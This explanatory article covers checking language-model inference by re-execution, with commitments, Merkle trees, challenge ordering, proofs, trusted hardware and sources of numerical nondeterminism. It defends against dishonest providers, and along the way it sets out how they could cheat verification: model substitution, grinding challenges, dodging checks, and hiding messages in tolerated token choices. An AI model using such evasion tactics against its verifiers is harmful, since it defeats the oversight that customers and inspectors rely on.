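# Verifying machine-learning computations by re-execution: replay, teacher forcing and numerical tolerance

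## What does it mean to check a neural-network computation by running it again?

Verification by re-execution means checking a reported computation by running it again and comparing the results. Suppose a company pays a hosting service for answers from Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters. The model's developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. The company sends a question and receives text. According to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, such a client cannot tell which model produced the answer, or whether the service stored the weights less precisely than advertised, cut the answer short, or made its random choices as promised. Because the weights are public, the company can download the model, or hire somebody to do so, enter the same question and see whether the same answer comes out.

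Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, writes the claim under test as f(x) = y, where x is the input, y is the reported output, and f is everything that turns the input into the output. The prover (here, the hosting service) runs the computation and reports the result. The verifier (the company, or its hired expert) checks the report by computing f(x) again, which is called a replay, and comparing the result with y.

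Most of the difficulty is in defining f. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking language-model outputs, defines it through a specification that both parties know: the model's architecture and weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the random seed. Two services with identical weights but different sampling settings compute different functions. The prover must also fix its claim before the check, or it could change the claim to suit the result.

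A successful replay shows that the agreed computation produces the reported output, but the output may still be false because the model itself can give false answers.

### From a prompt to one sampled token

Software first places the company's question in a template that marks who is speaking and where the reply should begin. It then splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The token numbers pass through the network's layers, 64 of them in Qwen2.5-32B, where most of the computation is multiplication by large tables of weights. The network then outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit makes that token more likely to come next. This computation from input to logits is called a forward pass. It involves no randomness, but chips round their results, so two honest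 runs that add the same numbers in a different order can produce slightly different logits.

Chance enters afterwards, in sampling. Many services first discard unlikely candidates: top-k filtering keeps the k highest-scoring tokens, and top-p filtering keeps the likeliest tokens until their probabilities together reach a threshold. For the draw itself, most modern serving programs use a method that Karvonen and colleagues describe, the Gumbel-Max trick. The program draws a random number g for each remaining token from a fixed distribution (the Gumbel distribution) and picks the token with the highest value of

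logit + T × g.

T is the temperature, which sets how much chance affects which token is picked. At T = 0 the token with the highest logit is always picked, which is called greedy decoding. The random draws come from a random-number generator that starts from a seed, and the same seed always produces the same draws.

Suppose the prompt ends in "The capital of France is" and only three tokens are left in the running. The numbers here are invented.

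| Candidate | Logit | Random draw g | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 9.0 | −0.3 | 8.7 | 8.85 |
| a | 7.5 | 1.6 | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| located | 7.0 | 0.2 | 7.2 | 7.1 |

At temperature 1 the program outputs "a". A verifier with the same logits, seed and temperature also gets "a". Without the seed, the verifier would know only that "a" comes up about one time in six at these logits, which is weak evidence either way. If the prover had promised temperature 1 but secretly used 0.5, it would have output "Paris" here, and the replay would have exposed the mismatch.

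The program appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the procedure for the next one. It processes all the prompt's tokens together in a single forward pass, called the prefill. It then generates new tokens one at a time, with one forward pass for each, in a phase called the decode. Each sampled token becomes part of the input for all later ones, so one different choice can change the rest of the answer.

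### Finding one's own bugs

The simplest use of a replay is for an honest operator to check whether its own service computes what it should. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three separate faults that degraded answers from its Claude models in August and September of that year.

- From 5 August a routing error sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. At first this touched 0.8% of the model's requests, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16%.
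- On 25 August a misconfiguration on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, began to give high probability to tokens that hardly ever belong in the context. Some people who had asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.
- New sampling code, deployed at about the same time, exposed a bug in a compiler. A fast approximate search for the likeliest tokens sometimes lost the likeliest one of all.

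Karvonen and colleagues, who cite the case as a reason for verification, treat the last two as a single bug. The two had different causes, and Anthropic rolled them back separately.

Users began complaining in early August, but the company didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the damage, partly because Claude's answers are often good despite an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could look at. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on.

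A replay is finer-grained than an evaluation of average quality because it compares individual tokens. If a Thai greeting appeared in the middle of an English answer, a correct implementation would give that token a very low score, which would reveal the error at that position. But this requires a correct implementation to compare with. The compiler bug appeared only at certain batch sizes (the number of requests processed together) and in certain model configurations, and Anthropic's example program gave correct results on ordinary processors. A replay with the same compiler and settings could have repeated the error and failed to detect it.

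### Catching a cheaper substitute

A paying customer may worry that a hosting service is not running the model as advertised. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) describes the economic reasons a service has to depart from what it advertises. The service can save memory and computation by using coarser number formats, compressing the intermediate results it keeps for a long conversation, or replacing the model with a pruned or distilled version. It can also shorten the customer's prompt or slip in its own instructions to steer the answers.

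The usual example is Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that many other companies also serve. Moonshot AI complained in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that the model's performance varied from vendor to vendor and that customers had no easy way to check. It responded with a public test of tool calls, which are structured requests a model outputs to have an outside program run. The test sends a fixed set of prompts to a vendor and compares the resulting tool calls with those of Moonshot's own service (EvalScope, *K2-Vendor-Verifier*). Some vendors scored only 61–72% similarity, according to Karvonen and colleagues.

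Such a figure does not prove cheating. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* ran the genuine Kimi K2 weights on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, and counted 218 successful tool calls where Moonshot's service produced 1,286 on the same test. Most of the shortfall came from the prompt template. vLLM silently dropped a setting, so the prompt lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continued the conversation in plain text instead of calling a tool. Repairs to the template raised the count to about 1,000. Part of the remaining gap arose because Moonshot's service blocks calls to tools that the request has not declared, which vLLM did not do at the time.

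The episode shows why the choice of input to a replay matters. A replay of the faulty run passes if the record begins with the tokens that entered the network, because the network processed the malformed prompt correctly. If the record begins with the customer's messages instead, the verifier applies the proper template, gets a different prompt, and detects the fault. For a customer, therefore, x has to be the request as sent, and f has to include the template and any restriction on the output.

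Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* presents a broader test that Moonshot has since built. Moonshot traced a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings, then found widespread differences between its own service and those of third parties. The new suite includes long mathematical problems because they reveal errors that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

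Tests of this kind compare behaviour over many prompts, so they cannot verify any particular answer. They also use known prompts, which a dishonest vendor could recognise and handle with special care. A replay can use the customer's real traffic, and at temperature 0 it needs no shared seed or help from the vendor. Karvonen and colleagues tried replay at temperature 0 in a small case study of companies that serve the open model Llama 3.1 8B.

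### Checking declarations between rivals

Cankaya considers a harder setting, in which rival nations have agreed to restrain AI development and each wants to know that the other complies. The owner of a data centre declares what its chips computed, and an outside party selects some of the declared computations and repeats them. Cankaya treats the owner as a covert adversary, which obeys the rules only while it expects violations to be detected.

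Which differences matter depends on who is checking. A company that buys a model's answers can ignore deviations too small to affect their quality, but an inspector cannot, because a prover may use any tolerated deviation to hide a message in its choice among plausible tokens or to run undeclared work alongside the declared work. The inspector may also lack the model's weights, which a customer of an open model has.

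### Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware

There are two main alternatives to replay. One is a cryptographic proof of inference, in which the prover attaches a mathematical object to its answer that is very unlikely to exist unless the stated weights and input produced the stated output. The verifier can check this object without running the model or having the weights. A zero-knowledge proof also hides the weights and, if necessary, the input from the verifier.

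*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) ran zkLLM, an early system for such proofs from 2024, on a 7-billion-parameter model and measured 47.8 seconds for 2,048 tokens, excluding one-off setup. This was 249 times as long as the plain computation on the same machine. The reputation of such proofs for being impractically slow rests largely on zkLLM. Ong and colleagues extrapolated its published timings to a 2,000-token answer and estimated 23 days to generate the commitment and another 18 to validate it. But they assumed a separate proof for every token, and a prover can cover a whole sequence at once.

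Newer proof systems cost less. Solberg reports that proving a 4,096-token sequence through all of Qwen2.5-32B took 92.5 seconds on a single GPU and cost 6.4 cents. Repeating the same computation took 1.86 seconds, which comes to about 0.13 cents at the same GPU price. Across the sequence lengths tested, a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it covers.

The guarantee these proofs give is limited. Solberg's system proves statements about an integer version of the model, because a proof needs arithmetic with exactly one right result. On a standard text set, the integer version and the ordinary model had the same top-scoring token at 86.3% of positions, so a service that wants to prove its answers has to serve a slightly different model. The proofs are also not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights of a closed model. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic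 that Solberg describes, hides the weights and handles a model of 400 billion parameters. By default, each of its proofs covers a single token, and it does not check random sampling. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to prove ordinary floating-point inference directly.

None of this was a commercial product in September 2026. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no such product at the four vendors it examined, and rated the technique as still needing research and development. That assessment predates the November systems, and its judgement that the overhead is orders of magnitude too high now looks too strong for models of Qwen's size. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the overhead by having the prover commit to all the intermediate values but reveal only those along one path through the network. Verification then takes about 12 milliseconds,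 but it checks only a small part of the computation.

One form of trusted hardware, a GPU with a trusted execution environment, isolates the running program and signs a statement of which code it loaded. The verifier checks the signature. The slowdown is small. *FlashProve-Next* cites measurements on an H100, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia, in which throughput fell by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. But the verifier has to trust the manufacturer and trust that nobody with physical access to the machine has defeated its protections.

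| Method | Extra cost to the prover | What the verifier needs | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Keeping records of inputs and settings | Weights, inputs, and hardware for up to one more run | Its own machines and reference implementation, and its rule for accepting small differences |
| Cryptographic proof | Tens to hundreds of times the original computation | The proof and a short identifier of the weights; 19 seconds on one processor core for Solberg's 4,096-token proof | Cryptographic assumptions and the correctness of the proof software |
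| Trusted hardware | About 3–15% of throughput on an H100 | A signed statement from the chip | The chip's manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering |

Replay is the obvious choice for the company in the opening example because the weights are public, the prompts are the company's own, and the hosting service has almost no extra work to do. Replay works less well when outsiders also want assurance. They must either trust the verifier or obtain the weights and prompts and run the model again, whereas anyone can check a cryptographic proof later.

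## What must be fixed in advance for a replay to prove anything?

A replay is evidence only if the prover fixed its claim before it knew what the verifier would check. Suppose the hosting service answered the company's question with a cheaper model. The company has kept the answer, so the service cannot replace it, but the service can still look for a seed, temperature or number format that makes the answer look right. An inspector checking a rival's data centre is worse off because they never saw the original outputs. The owner could wait until the inspector had chosen a computation, run it honestly for the first time, and present the result as the original.

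The prover must make a binding commitment to the weights, input, output, seed and settings of every computation before it learns which computations the verifier will check.

### Hashes and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string, 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that share one. A prover that publishes the hash of a record has therefore committed to that record. When the prover later hands over the record, the verifier hashes it and compares the result with the published hash.

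A hash on its own can reveal a record that is easy to guess. Anyone who suspects an answer was "yes" can hash "yes" and see whether the result matches. The prover prevents this by adding a long random number, called a salt, to the record before hashing it. *FlashProve-Next* uses a fresh 256-bit salt for each request, because an empty answer would otherwise always produce the same recognisable hash.

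With many records, the prover can commit to all of them through a single hash, the root of a Merkle tree. Suppose the service has four records. It hashes each one to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, and then hashes the results in pairs:

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The service publishes only the root. If the verifier later asks for record 3, the service sends that record with h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier hashes the record to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂, and checks that the result equals the published root. If the service had changed record 3, the result would not match. The other three records stay private, and a proof for one record in a million needs only 20 hashes.

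Each record must also identify its request. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) describes a protocol in which the provider commits to a summary of the model's internal values at every token. Every entry in the commitment tree includes the model's identifier, hashes of the prompt and the answer, a one-time number and the provider's public key, so the provider cannot present an entry from one request as evidence for another.

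A commitment prevents later changes, but a provider can still commit to something false. It could generate an answer with a model that needs less compute, run the advertised model over the finished text, and commit to the internal values from that second run. Liu found that this takes 97% as long as honest service, so it saves little time, but the Merkle tree does not prevent it.

### What the record has to contain

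**Weights.** If the record gives only a model's name, a service can use a 4-bit copy and later argue that the name covers it. The record must therefore include a hash of the weights in the format the service loads. If the service has converted the weights, this hash will differ from that of the developer's published file. For an open model, Solberg has the developer publish the conversion program so that anyone can recompute the hash from the original file. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) also proposes registering the version of the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the rule for choosing tokens, and the version of the software that runs the model.

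The prompt, including its chat template, must be fixed in advance. Otherwise, the prover can choose a template afterwards and use it as an innocent explanation for many mismatches. Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B and found that Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably caused much of their difference from the reference. The companies had not agreed to use a particular template, so the result showed only that they ran a different specification and was little evidence about the quality of their service. As the Kimi K2 case showed, the record must contain both the customer's messages and the tokens that entered the network, including any instructions that the service added.

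The record must include the exact output tokens, because different token sequences can spell the same text. Without them, a prover under inspection could replace the original output with the result of a later, honest run.

**Seed.** In the example of the capital of France, the token "a" had about one chance in six. A prover that had produced "a" by some other means could find a seed to justify it after about six tries. This search soon becomes hopeless for a long answer, because one seed has to account for every token. But a prover that picks its own seed in advance can still generate several answers and commit to the seed that gave the one it likes best. Letting the client pick the seed is safer, and Karvonen and colleagues want providers to accept one with each request.

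The sampling algorithm must be fixed because the same seed can give different tokens under different algorithms. Instead of using the Gumbel-Max trick, some serving software draws a single number between 0 and 1, adds up the candidate tokens' probabilities in order, and picks the token that brings the total above that number.

Speculative decoding complicates the record further. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them together. A token can arise in three ways: the large model accepts a proposed token, rejects it and draws a replacement, or accepts the whole batch and adds one more token. Karvonen and colleagues suggest logging which of the three happened at each position, but they have not tested this. The verifier would also need the draft model, and other variants of speculative decoding would need different logs.

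**Software, hardware and parallel layout.** These affect how the chips round their results. If they are left open, a prover caught in a mismatch can try one combination after another until it finds one that comes close, or can name a machine that the verifier doesn't have. Cankaya lists what a verifier needs in order to reproduce every bit of an inference run on Nvidia chips:

1. the hardware model;
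2. the exact weights, in the deployed number format;
3. the parallel layout, separately for prefill and decode;
4. the software versions and any custom kernels (the small programs that run on the GPU);
5. the batch size at each forward pass.

The list covers only the arithmetic and excludes sampling settings by design, so the prompt, output, seed and sampling rules must also be fixed. It also assumes that no kernel adds numbers in the order they happen to arrive.

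Cankaya's experiments show roughly how detailed the entries must be. Different GPUs of the same model, rented from two cloud companies, gave identical results, so a serial number is unnecessary. The software entry needs an exact version. On an A100 GPU, moving from version 12.8 to 12.9 of CUDA, Nvidia's programming toolkit, changed nothing, but the model's internal values under versions 11.8 and 12.1 differed by 1–5%. Placing whole layers on different GPUs had no effect, but splitting individual layers across GPUs can change the rounding.

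### Batch size changes during serving

An operator can record most of Cankaya's list once, when it starts the service. Batch size is the exception because it changes as requests arrive and finish, and many servers fill a free place at the next decode step. It should be recorded because a change in batch size may change the order in which the software adds numbers.

The log is small, with one whole number per forward pass. The average answer on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, was about 600 tokens long in late 2025, according to figures that Cankaya cites, so its log would hold about 600 numbers. In Cankaya's experiments, the contents of the other requests never affected the request under test, so the verifier can replace them with dummy text, which helps protect privacy.

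Some mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, may be exceptions. Karvonen and colleagues point out that capacity limits on each part can make one request's route depend on the others in the batch. For a model served that way, the prover has to record whole batches rather than just a count.

Recording the number of requests is also insufficient when prefill and decode share a forward pass. If all eight requests in a batch are in decode, each adds one token and the pass processes eight. If one is instead in prefill with a 5,000-token prompt, the pass processes 5,007. The batch size is eight in both cases, but the calculations have very different shapes. The prover therefore has to log, for every request in the pass, whether it was in prefill or decode and how long its sequence was.

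An inspector also has reason to check the declared batch size itself, because a ninth request in a batch declared as eight would be undeclared work.

### The order of the steps

A check proceeds in five steps.

1. Commit: the prover publishes the root of a Merkle tree over its records.
2. Challenge: the verifier selects some of the records at random.
3. Open: the prover hands over those records and the hashes that connect them to the root.
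4. Replay: the verifier checks the hashes and runs the recorded computations again.
5. Compare: the verifier decides whether the results agree closely enough.

The formal definition in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* follows the same order. The prover sends a first message about a committed model, receives a random challenge, and only then sends the rest of its proof.

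If the challenge comes before the commitment, the prover can run the correct computation only for the check. Liu describes this weakness in SVIP, an earlier scheme in which the verifier asks for evidence about the model's internal state after the service has answered. A dishonest provider can serve users from a cheaper model and run the advertised one only when the verifier asks. Liu tried 17 attacks with substitute models, and all of them passed this type of check. The setup almost guaranteed that result, because the verifier always examined the advertised model. All 17 attacks failed when the provider had to commit first.

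The prover must also be unable to predict the challenge. Hashing the root to make the selection means nobody has to send a challenge, but it also lets the prover make a false record, compute which records the check would cover, and, if the check would catch the false one, change it slightly and try again. Lim and Yong measured this attack on their own system, which proves selected sections of a computation cryptographically instead of replaying them. Each try took 12.5 milliseconds for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

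Their system divides GPT-2 into 27 sections and always checks two of them, plus a random sample of the other 25. One fabricated intermediate value spoils the sections on either side of it. Even if the verifier sampled 20 of the 25, it would miss both spoiled sections one time in 30. A prover with unlimited tries would therefore need about 30, which would take 0.4 seconds. If the challenge comes from an outside source after the prover commits, the prover gets only one try.

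*VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for networks of many independent machines, derives the challenge from all participants' roots once everyone has posted theirs. This is better than using one root, but a participant that posts last and can see the other roots could still try out variants of its own root. Lim and Yong have the verifier send a fresh random number or take one from a public beacon, which publishes random numbers on a schedule. The parties have to name the beacon round beforehand, since a prover that could choose among past rounds would pick one that favored it.

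The prover must also be limited to one accepted commitment per request. If it could register a hundred roots and pick one after the challenge, it would again have a hundred tries. Retries and new session numbers for the same request could also give it extra tries, so Lim and Yong tie them to the original request. Their software does not include the registration service that would enforce this.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that a provider can learn from early checks which parts of a long job the client tends to examine, and then cheat on the others. They advise clients to wait until the provider has submitted all its commitments before checking, or, if they must start earlier, to change their sampling strategy often.

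### Missing records

A check should fail at once if the record does not match the root or the prover cannot produce it. If missing records were excused, a prover with ten false records among a thousand could report a disk fault whenever the verifier asked for one of the ten and never fail a check. The procedure of Jin and colleagues counts a hash mismatch as a failure before any recomputation begins. Lim and Yong require that a refusal never count as acceptance, but leave the penalty to whoever runs the service.

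A prover may lose records because a disk fails. The parties can agree on how long the prover must keep its records, how quickly it must respond, and how many losses they will excuse, but each excused loss also gives the prover a chance to cheat.

Opening a record cannot reveal computations that the prover never entered in the tree. A customer can ask for the record of any request it sent, and should treat a missing record as a failure. An inspector has no list of requests to check against, so it needs separate evidence of what ran, for example from taps on the data centre's network.

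### When the weights are secret

Only the developer can replay a closed model, so the developer's customers would have to take its word for the result. They can still ask that software or hardware they trust check the weights against a published hash.

Jin and colleagues run the replay on the provider's premises, in a trusted execution environment on an ordinary processor, so the weights never leave the provider. The provider must publish a hash of its model before it signs any contract, so that it cannot prepare a doctored model for a particular client. While it answers requests, it stores the values that pass between groups of layers and sends their hashes to the client. The client later picks a group. The program in the trusted environment loads only those layers, checks their hashes, recomputes their output from the stored input, and reports to the client whether the result agrees within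 a tolerance.

The provider computes the hashes itself, but each group of layers takes the previous group's output as its input, so a false value makes the calculation wrong in at least one group. The chain starts from the client's own prompt and the published weight hash, neither of which the provider can alter. A client that checks only some groups can still miss the one with the error. For Llama 3.1 8B in groups of four layers, record-keeping lengthened a request by 4% and a check took 12.5 seconds.

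*Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a way to identify secret weights without a replay. An open-source server runs in a protected virtual machine, hashes the weights as it loads them, and includes the hash in the statement the hardware signs. A verifier who has read the server's code can trust the hash without seeing the weights.

A verifier can also check a cryptographic proof without having the weights. Lim and Yong verified one for Llama 2 70B in 46.3 seconds, although it covered only 5 of the model's 163 sections. However, both their proofs and Solberg's may leak information about the weights. Solberg plans a commitment that hides them.

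In all these arrangements, somebody has to establish that the hash belongs to the model the provider advertises. Anyone can do this for an open model. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) gives the task to a trusted registrar, which receives the architecture and weights before the first request, checks them, and publishes an identifier. To offer the same assurance, the developer of a closed model would have to show its weights to such a registrar or let a protected program test them. If the developer registers the hash itself, customers can tell whether the weights have changed since registration, but not whether the registered weights were the advertised ones.

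## Why do two honest runs of the same model give different numbers?

The hardware, software and batch size in a replay record matter because they set the order in which a computer adds numbers, and rounding can make the sum depend on that order.

### Rounding depends on the order of addition

Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even whole numbers. The exact result of 256 + 1 lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for such ties rounds it to 256. So:

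(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

Floating-point addition keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so unlike exact addition it is not associative, meaning that grouping the same numbers differently can change their sum. In a demonstration from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, a program added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results. The exact sum was zero.

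A language model adds numbers on a much larger scale, because every entry in a matrix product is a sum:

y = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x_K w_K

The x's are the values that enter a layer, and the w's are weights. In each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, one of the matrix products consists of 9,728 such sums per token, each with 2,560 terms.

GPUs usually add the terms in a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits and round only the total to bfloat16. This rounding removes many small differences but enlarges others. For example, 256.9999 becomes 256, while 257.0001 becomes 258. The next layer then starts from different inputs, and the difference can grow as it passes through the model.

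### How a rounding error changes a token

At temperature 0, a changed logit matters only if it changes which token has the highest score. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured both the changes in logits and the gap between the two highest. They ran three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three types of Nvidia GPU and recorded the gap at 2.6 million positions. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, far too wide for rounding to close. But at about 1% of positions the gap was under 0.1, which means the top token was at most about 10% likelier than the runner-up.

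In bfloat16, moving to another type of GPU changed the gap by a median of 0.063. This is about the spacing between neighbouring bfloat16 values from 8 to 16, which is 0.0625. At the first token where two runs differed, the median gap was 0.125.

These figures explain why long answers nearly always diverge. Suppose 0.6% of positions have a gap smaller than the typical shift, and half of all shifts favour the runner-up. About 0.3% of tokens then flip, and the chance of at least one flip in an answer of 600 tokens is

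1 − (1 − 0.003)⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 84%.

Cooper and colleagues used a formula of this kind to predict how many answers would diverge. The median prediction was 1.5 times the measured number, so the formula is a rough guide.

Greater precision makes flips rarer. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) processed the same sequences alone and in a batch of 32 with the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B. The most likely token changed at 320 of 32,640 positions in bfloat16, at 45 in float16, which has three more binary digits of precision, and at none in the 32-bit format. When they repeated the run alone, no token changed in any format. Flips could still occur in the 32-bit format, because Cooper and colleagues found that the number of vulnerable positions falls in proportion to the size of the error, without reaching a level at which flips stop.

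Random sampling compares the tokens' scores after adding the random draws. In the earlier capital-of-France example, "a" beat "Paris" by 9.1 to 8.7 at temperature 1. Ordinary rounding differences would very rarely overturn a lead of 0.4, but a different draw could have produced a near-tie between the same two tokens.

### Causes in the chip and the software

Cankaya tested many of the possible causes by changing one condition at a time on rented Nvidia GPUs. The tests used unmodified versions of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, another common program for running models, with no special settings for reproducibility. Prompts were typically 10,000 tokens long. For comparisons during decode, Cankaya gave both runs the same tokens so an early flip could not change the later inputs. A distance of zero between two sets of results meant they agreed in every bit.

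**Tensor cores**, the parts of an Nvidia GPU that multiply small blocks of matrices, add numbers in an order built into the chip. On an A100, each step adds eight products to a running total. The hardware first aligns the numbers to the largest one and cuts off any bits beyond the last one it keeps. *Hawkeye* (2026) reconstructed this procedure from tests on the A100's generation, Ampere. The number of bits kept varies between GPUs, and *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) cites experiments that found 24 on the V100, 25 on the A100 and 26 on the H100. In one example from *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025), a V100 returned 2.25 + 2⁻²² in one case and 2.25 in another, where two small products had been cut off.

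Cankaya ran a 1,134-token prompt ten times on each of seven GPU products. The H100 and the newer H200 agreed exactly, as did two versions of the A100. The distance between internal values was 0.526 for the A100 and H100, and 0.496 for the A100 and A40. Cankaya attributes all such differences to a change of architecture, but the A100 and A40 are both Ampere chips, so recording only the chip's generation is not enough to rule out these differences.

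**Choice of kernel.** Above the level of the tensor core, software sets the order of addition. Nvidia's matrix library contains many kernels for the same multiplication and picks one based on the shape of the matrices. For example, a kernel that divides a 1,024-by-1,024 result into 128-by-128 tiles produces 64 tiles, enough to occupy only 64 of the 132 processing units on an H100. A split-K kernel uses the idle units by dividing each sum into parts, computing the parts separately, and adding the partial sums. This is faster for small matrices, but it changes the rounding.

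Some software times several kernel configurations on the machine and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran the same search on three types of GPU, it chose the same configuration on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating the search on one GPU changed the choice for 1 of the 9, because some configurations were nearly equal in speed and their ranking varied between timings. Repeating a run on a server that uses such software therefore requires recording the chosen configuration as well as the software version.

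### Batch size and scheduling

Batch size affects rounding because it changes the shape of the matrices. During decode, the number of rows equals the number of requests in the batch. During prefill, it equals the number of requests multiplied by the length of their prompts.

Changing the batch size does not always change the result. In Cankaya's decode tests, batches of four and five requests sometimes gave exactly the same result for the first request, though such matches became rarer as sequences grew longer. In prefill, batch size mattered less for longer sequences. Above about 4,000 tokens, the library used the same kernels for every batch size, and the results no longer differed.

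The 4,000-token limit does not apply to other models and chips. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty used Qwen2.5-0.5B on an L4, a smaller GPU. With sequences of 512 tokens, none of the batch sizes they tried changed the gap between the top two logits. At 384 tokens, a batch of 32 still left the gap unchanged, but batches of 8 and 16 changed it at about 54% of positions. A verifier that estimated benign noise from 512-token prompts alone would find none, and might reject honest runs of other lengths.

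Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, found that the results of embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for searching, varied with batch size on ordinary processors as well as on Nvidia and Apple GPUs. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, however, got identical results on an Apple GPU for the operations they tested, so whether results vary depends on the software and model.

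Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also report that dynamic INT8 quantisation is an exception to Cankaya's finding that the contents of the other requests don't matter. This method converts values to 8-bit integers using a scale computed during the run. If all the inputs in a batch share one scale, an unusually large value in one of them changes the rounding of the rest. In their tests this changed entries of the embedding by up to 0.03, while switching from an x86 to an ARM processor at 32-bit precision changed them by at most 0.00000019. Re-running a language model served with such a shared scale would require a record of the whole batch, since dummy text could not replace the other requests.

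The server can also handle a single request in different ways. It may process a long prompt in several chunks, or reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same text. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested these choices in vLLM's default mode on an H200 by counting how often two runs produced complete sets of logits that were identical in every bit.

| Difference between the two runs | Identical results, Llama 3.1 8B | Identical results, Gemma 3 4B |
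|---|---|---|
| Size and order of the batch | 177 of 296 | 70 of 296 |
| Division of the prompt into chunks | 49 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Prefill instead of decode | 53 of 384 | 5 of 384 |
| Stored results from an earlier request | 3 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The third row matters most for replay, because the prover had to generate the answer by decode, while a verifier that already has the answer can process all of it in one prefill. The fourth row points to a gap in Cankaya's list of what to record. Stored results keep the rounding from the request that first produced them, so a verifier that wants to match every bit would also need to know how the server processed that earlier request.

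### Parallel layout, approximations and versions

Cankaya ran Mistral Small 3 on one, two and four A100s and found that placing whole layers on different GPUs did not change the results. Each GPU passes its output to the next without further rounding. Tensor parallelism splits individual layers, which may leave each GPU with only part of a sum. The system then has to add the parts, so the number of GPUs affects the order of addition.

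Some differences do not come from addition. Attention, the operation by which a model weighs earlier tokens, uses exponentials, which Nvidia GPUs approximate with built-in tables. Cankaya found that the results could differ from the correctly rounded value by up to two units in the last binary digit. The results were the same every time on a given chip, but the tables differ between architectures. The sines and cosines that encode a token's position come from software libraries, which can also disagree slightly.

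A new library version can change any of the software choices. In Qwen2.5 7B, the 1–5% difference between CUDA 11.8 and 12.1 built up from layer to layer. Cankaya attributes it to a revised set of kernels, citing Nvidia's release notes. The notes for the harmless update from 12.8 to 12.9 list no new kernels for the A100.

### Expert routing can enlarge a small difference

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router picks the highest-scoring experts for each token. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding error can change which one processes the token. The token then passes through different weights, which may alter the logits far more than the rounding error alone would. *IsoMoE* (2026) notes that numerical differences between runs can make reinforcement learning unstable, especially in models with expert routing.

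Routing in a mixture-of-experts model can amplify a difference between two runs, but something else has to cause the difference first. Cankaya ran three such models with contexts of about 120,000 tokens, and each gave identical probabilities when the run was repeated.

### Which computations fail to repeat under fixed conditions?

The causes described so far give the same result whenever the conditions are the same, but atomic additions can give different results even on the same machine with the same inputs. Many processing units add their partial results to one place in memory, and the hardware guarantees that every addition happens but does not fix the order. The order depends on when each unit finishes, which can vary with memory delays, clock speed and chip temperature.

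Thinking Machines Lab argues that a typical forward pass contains no atomic additions, so this race would not explain the variation in language-model outputs that people often blame on it. Its test program repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits each time. A server's output still seems random to customers because they do not control how many other requests arrive at the same moment.

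Cankaya's experiments largely support this account. With the GPU model, software, number format, parallel layout and batch size fixed, nearly all repeated runs were identical. The exceptions were some models with weights stored as integers. Qwen3 8B gave identical results in AWQ, one such format. In GPTQ, another, it did so with the Marlin kernel, but not when Cankaya turned Marlin off and vLLM fell back on exllama, a kernel whose source code contains atomic additions. Kimi-K2-Thinking was the only mixture-of-experts model whose results differed between runs, and Cankaya traced this to the conversion of its 4-bit weights.

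Even with a full record of the settings, a verifier cannot recover the order in which atomic additions arrived. A prover that wants repeatable runs therefore has to avoid kernels that use them, and a verifier should ask which kernel ran as well as which format the weights were in.

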